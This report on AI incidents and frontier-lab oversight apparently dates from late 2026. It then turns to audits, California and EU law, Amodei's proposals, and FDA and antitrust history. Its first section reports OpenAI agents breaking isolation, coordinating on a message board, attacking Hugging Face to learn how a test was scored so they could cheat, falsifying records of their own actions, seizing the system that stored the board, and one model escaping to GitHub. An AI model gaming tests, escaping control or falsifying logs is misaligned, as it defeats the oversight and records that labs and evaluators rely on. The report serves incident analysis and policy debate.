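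### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI risks, to examine how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them access to its models worth about $400,000 for the work.

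The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also cites AISI's account of its own incident to show that agents other than OpenAI's have improvised message boards.

The researchers who investigated the attack concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had first said that they wanted to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a general way to cheat. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

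The researchers also found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small experiments. Labs and outside evaluators rely on such records to check what a model did, so falsification could become a serious problem, though it did little damage here.

Repeated visits gave the researchers better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample could make it look as if almost every agent had joined the attack. After the researchers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents had attacked Hugging Face.

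### What the investigators couldn't see

OpenAI set the dates and questions for the researchers' investigation. The questions covered the agents' behaviour but not how OpenAI had run its own investigation or what it planned to change. The researchers also couldn't examine the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's network. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

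The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is the most important question for judging the company. Air crash investigators, by comparison, can investigate without an invitation, and they examine the airline and the regulator as well as the plane.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about the draft, but it stood by its findings.

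Some limits were unrelated to OpenAI's terms. The records were so long that the researchers relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The agents reading the records made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied.

The researchers had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

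### Mission, competition or public duty

OpenAI disclosed one of its two cases much faster than the other, although its charter and rivals were the same in both, so a developer's mission alone doesn't explain how quickly it disclosed. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its connection to the attack there on the day it found it, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems, so they might soon have identified the source themselves. OpenAI took much longer to report the case in Australia, where nobody had noticed anything.

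This suggests that OpenAI disclosed incidents fastest when the facts were likely to come out anyway. But the attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious, which is a good reason to report it sooner. OpenAI had also voluntarily disclosed on 20 July that it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

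Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence in favor of mission-driven developers. Anthropic searched for incidents and published what it found, even though no victim was about to expose it. Competition may also have helped, since OpenAI had already received the worst of the bad publicity. Anthropic praised OpenAI's openness but listed four ways in which its own incidents differed, most of which made Anthropic look better. It also urged other labs to do similar reviews, so this looks like a small example of the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for.

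Competition can discourage openness too. OpenAI cited intellectual property for several of the cuts to the METR report. Google reportedly confirmed its incident only after the press found out. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the news site The Information broke the story of an earlier internal case at Meta, in which an employee exposed user data to colleagues after following an AI agent's advice. These cases suggest that journalists can force disclosure when a company doesn't volunteer it, but there are too few of them to show that profit-seeking labs are more secretive.

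Public duty didn't prevent the failure either, since agents also misbehaved in AISI's tests.

A legal duty to report can help only if it falls on somebody who knows what happened. In September, after an affected organisation reported a data breach, Spain's data protection authority announced it as the first in its records attributed to an autonomous AI agent (Help Net Security, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, 2026). Of the four main victims in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases whose response is known, only Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. A reporting duty that applied only to victims would probably have missed the other three intrusions.

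### Why careful labs can look worse

Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. If it had checked only 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them. A low count may therefore only mean that a lab hasn't looked hard enough, as with airlines' reports of their own mistakes.

The known cases are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants labs to keep systematic logs and let independent researchers investigate the worst incidents.

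The cases are also not fully independent. Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved in all three of Anthropic's incidents, also works for other labs. If one faulty environment caused incidents at several labs, those incidents would be better evidence about Irregular than about the labs' missions or owners.

Later cases are even harder to compare. In October, AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an attack that the AI search company Perplexity blocked and related attacks that succeeded elsewhere.

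Neither case is known to have begun in a developer's tests, so neither belongs in the table. But Hugging Face couldn't tell at first that its attacker came from a lab. Other victims may face the same uncertainty, and a lab that never checks its records may not know that its own agent was responsible.

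## Laws, audits and approval before release

In the incidents of 2026, the labs mostly decided for themselves how hard to look for rogue agents and when to tell the people affected. Laws can take some of those decisions away from them. In December 2026, public oversight of frontier labs ranged from unenforceable promises to the power, in Europe, to take a model off the market.

### Promises to the White House

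The White House Accord of 29 September has four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

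Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditors report to the company's board, and the public may learn little from them unless the company publishes their findings.

On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the promises AI companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023.

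In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned those eight earlier promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on evidence each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

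The low scores don't prove that the companies broke their promises. They had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the 16 companies barely develop models. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because a company that tested its models might have done so without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies set a deadline, for example six months after making a promise, for reporting what they have done.

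The federal government also wants to see models before the public does. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that provides for a 30-day review of powerful new models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but PPC Land (2026) reports that he delayed signing it after the industry, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026). In October a new federal task force told the labs to report incidents as well (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

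### Laws that require disclosure or an audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is stronger because it has penalties. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

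SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents are mostly deaths, injuries and cases where a model deceives its developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody, such as the one at Australia's Medicare portal, may therefore not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 15 minutes in the year to September 2026.

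A company can also comply with SB 53 without changing much. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and he worries that Meta or xAI could easily game a requirement to report risks. Nobody has yet measured whether the law has made any lab's models safer.

The best baseline for measuring disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, only slightly above the 2023 average of 37.

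Part of that fall comes from new questions and newly included companies. But Meta's score also halved, OpenAI's fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had previously published. IBM, a profit-seeking company that sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, while Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, so a mission doesn't seem to make a lab especially open. But the index covers much besides safety, including energy use and the pay of data workers.

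Illinois's SB 315 goes further than disclosure by adding outside audits of developers' safety practices. The law is too new to show whether these audits change what developers do, and the results will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier labs. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must normally test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

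The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $35 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.05 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

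Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Withdrawing a model also has little effect once its weights are public.

So far there is only slight evidence of an effect. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. But more open companies may simply have been more willing to sign, and the index came out before the Commission could impose fines.

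### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. Amodei compared AI with aircraft and medicines and asked for a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. His essay of 30 November went further, because it covered models that a lab is still training or using only internally. It set out five principles for a law:

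1. Labs would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models and audit the labs.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the labs.
4. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and regulators could extend the wait.
5. The government could block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

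Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. He also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A company that followed the rules would still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

Critics doubt both the proposal and the company behind it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI, who thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the essay but says Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock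 suggests writing the law Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has improved the chances of some safety law, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump can still veto it.

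### When companies pay their auditors

An auditor who gives a client bad news may lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

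The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the technicians' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied.

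Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them. The problem was therefore mainly how factories hired auditors, and choosing more honest people wouldn't have been enough to fix it. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

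Better audits changed how factories behaved partly because the regulator could punish heavy polluters and even close them. An honest report to a company's own board might have less effect. The researchers also made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

Anthropic's June plan comes close to the Gujarat system. According to The Decoder, it would require labs to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop labs from picking the most lenient evaluator. The White House Accord has no such system. A law could go further by requiring every lab to pay into a common fund, which the regulator would use to pay the evaluators.

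AI evaluations would be harder to re-check than smoke measurements. A second technician with the right instrument can measure the same chimney, but there is no comparable instrument for AI safety, and evaluators need the lab's cooperation to examine a model. Randomly assigning evaluators to labs also requires enough qualified people who don't depend on the labs for their next job.

### What approval did to medicines

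Approval before release can prevent harm, but it can also delay or prevent useful inventions. Regulators have faced this trade-off longest with medicines. Under a 1938 American law, a company could normally start selling a new drug 60 days after notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Her requests kept the drug off the American market. It was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

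Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe. They couldn't sell it until the FDA approved it, however long that took.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the law had harmed patients. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict that the number would have stayed at about 40 without the law, so he blamed the law for the whole difference. He also found little sign that it had kept many useless drugs off the market. Overall, he thought the law harmed patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

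Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that Peltzman's method couldn't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. For example, the easiest discoveries may have run out, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, where drug rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the stricter rules, those rules cut it by about half. That effect is large, though smaller than Peltzman's method suggests.

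A count of missing drugs also leaves out the disasters that regulators prevented, and preventing disasters is the main reason to require approval for AI. Peltzman's estimate is therefore better evidence about how much approval might reduce capability than about whether it would be worthwhile.

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA by letting it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency committed to deadlines for its reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. If 1 per cent of the other drugs left the market, about 5 per cent of the deadline drugs would.

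The estimate is very imprecise because companies rarely withdraw drugs, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. But severe warnings were also more common among the deadline drugs, and a later study by Carpenter and others again linked approvals close to the deadline to more safety problems. Some difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous, which would explain part of the pattern.

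A 30-day review of an AI model could create similar pressure, particularly if several labs submit models at once. Legislators would need to specify what happens if the reviewers haven't finished in time. If the lab can release the model anyway, a slow or understaffed regulator provides little protection, but if it can't, the regulator may hold back harmless models for months. Letting regulators extend the review for a stated reason is a reasonable compromise, though labs would probably fight every extension.

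### Capture and expertise

In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry or its biggest companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year is trivial for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up, so a large lab may gain from a rule even if it costs the lab money too.

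The charge that regulation favors large developers doesn't fit California's law very well, because the law exempts start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. The charge is stronger against a licensing system that makes every developer buy the same expensive tests. Regulators could reduce the burden on small developers by testing only the most capable models, whoever makes them.

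Bullock's complaint points to the opposite danger, a law too weak to restrain the labs. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project similarly argue, according to Common Dreams, that nobody can reliably work out how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one by one would mostly give the labs an official endorsement. The FAA's clearance of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that regulators can approve a dangerous product even in an industry with decades of experience. If Westover and Sheffield are right, a fixed limit on capability would be safer than case-by-case approval, although regulators would still have to decide where to set it.

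Governments also have too few experts. OpenAI's plan for regulating AI would make CAISI the government's main testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that the plan "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, an auditor can't check whether a lab passed a test until somebody has designed one that everyone accepts.

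CAISI has measured the abilities of Chinese models well, so a government body can have the expertise to test AI models. But checking a lab's claims about its own unreleased models is a bigger job. Licensed evaluators could do some of it, and a regulator could pay salaries close to the industry's, as INPO did in nuclear power. Even then, the people best qualified to inspect a lab may have recently worked for one or hope to.

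### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The labs could try to agree on a slowdown without waiting for Congress, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. A shared pause could be treated as automatically illegal, because competitors who agree to stop developing a product are restricting output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

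Anthropic's delay to its next model doesn't raise the same problem, because a company that slows down by itself makes no agreement. OpenAI's charter might raise it, according to Felstead, because OpenAI would have to work out an arrangement with the rival it promised to help.

The White House's encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect the labs either. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. Agreeing on how to test models, as proposed in the Accord, carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train them.

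There is good reason for legal scrutiny of an agreement between labs to pause development, because the labs could profit from it. Suppose new models would normally push the price of a task down from $10 to $7 over the next six months. If every lab stops developing new models for that time, customers may keep paying $10, and the labs earn an extra $3 per task. The labs would then have a reason to make the pause longer than safety requires, which is how the "safety cartel" that critics fear could work.

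Felstead proposes several ways to allow real safety agreements without permitting this. Congress could extend an existing law on joint research, which protects cooperating companies from triple damages and from having their agreements automatically ruled illegal, but excludes agreements to restrict output. The extension would cover pauses that follow a specific danger, provided they are public, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching competition law.

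Regulators could act sooner. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they could issue new ones that cover AI safety. The labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. But none of these changes would make a reluctant lab join. A law that set the limit itself would bind every lab under American jurisdiction and leave them nothing to negotiate. This is a strong argument for Amodei's approach over a private agreement.

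### The Chinese competitors

American law can't directly slow a lab in China. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei accepts that the risk is real and says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

His waiting period could use up much of that lead. In the earlier example of a lab that needs 90 days to build its next model, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 30 to 45 days to each generation. After four generations, the lab would be four to six months behind where it would have been, which could erase a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept their current pace. They would probably slow somewhat, because they learn partly from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

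Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He supports three export bills that lawmakers were trying to attach to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. OpenAI supports the bills too, and they would also hold back both companies' cheap Chinese competitors.

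Export controls can increase American labs' lead, but they give safety researchers more time only if the labs develop AI more slowly than before. thezvi thinks the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.
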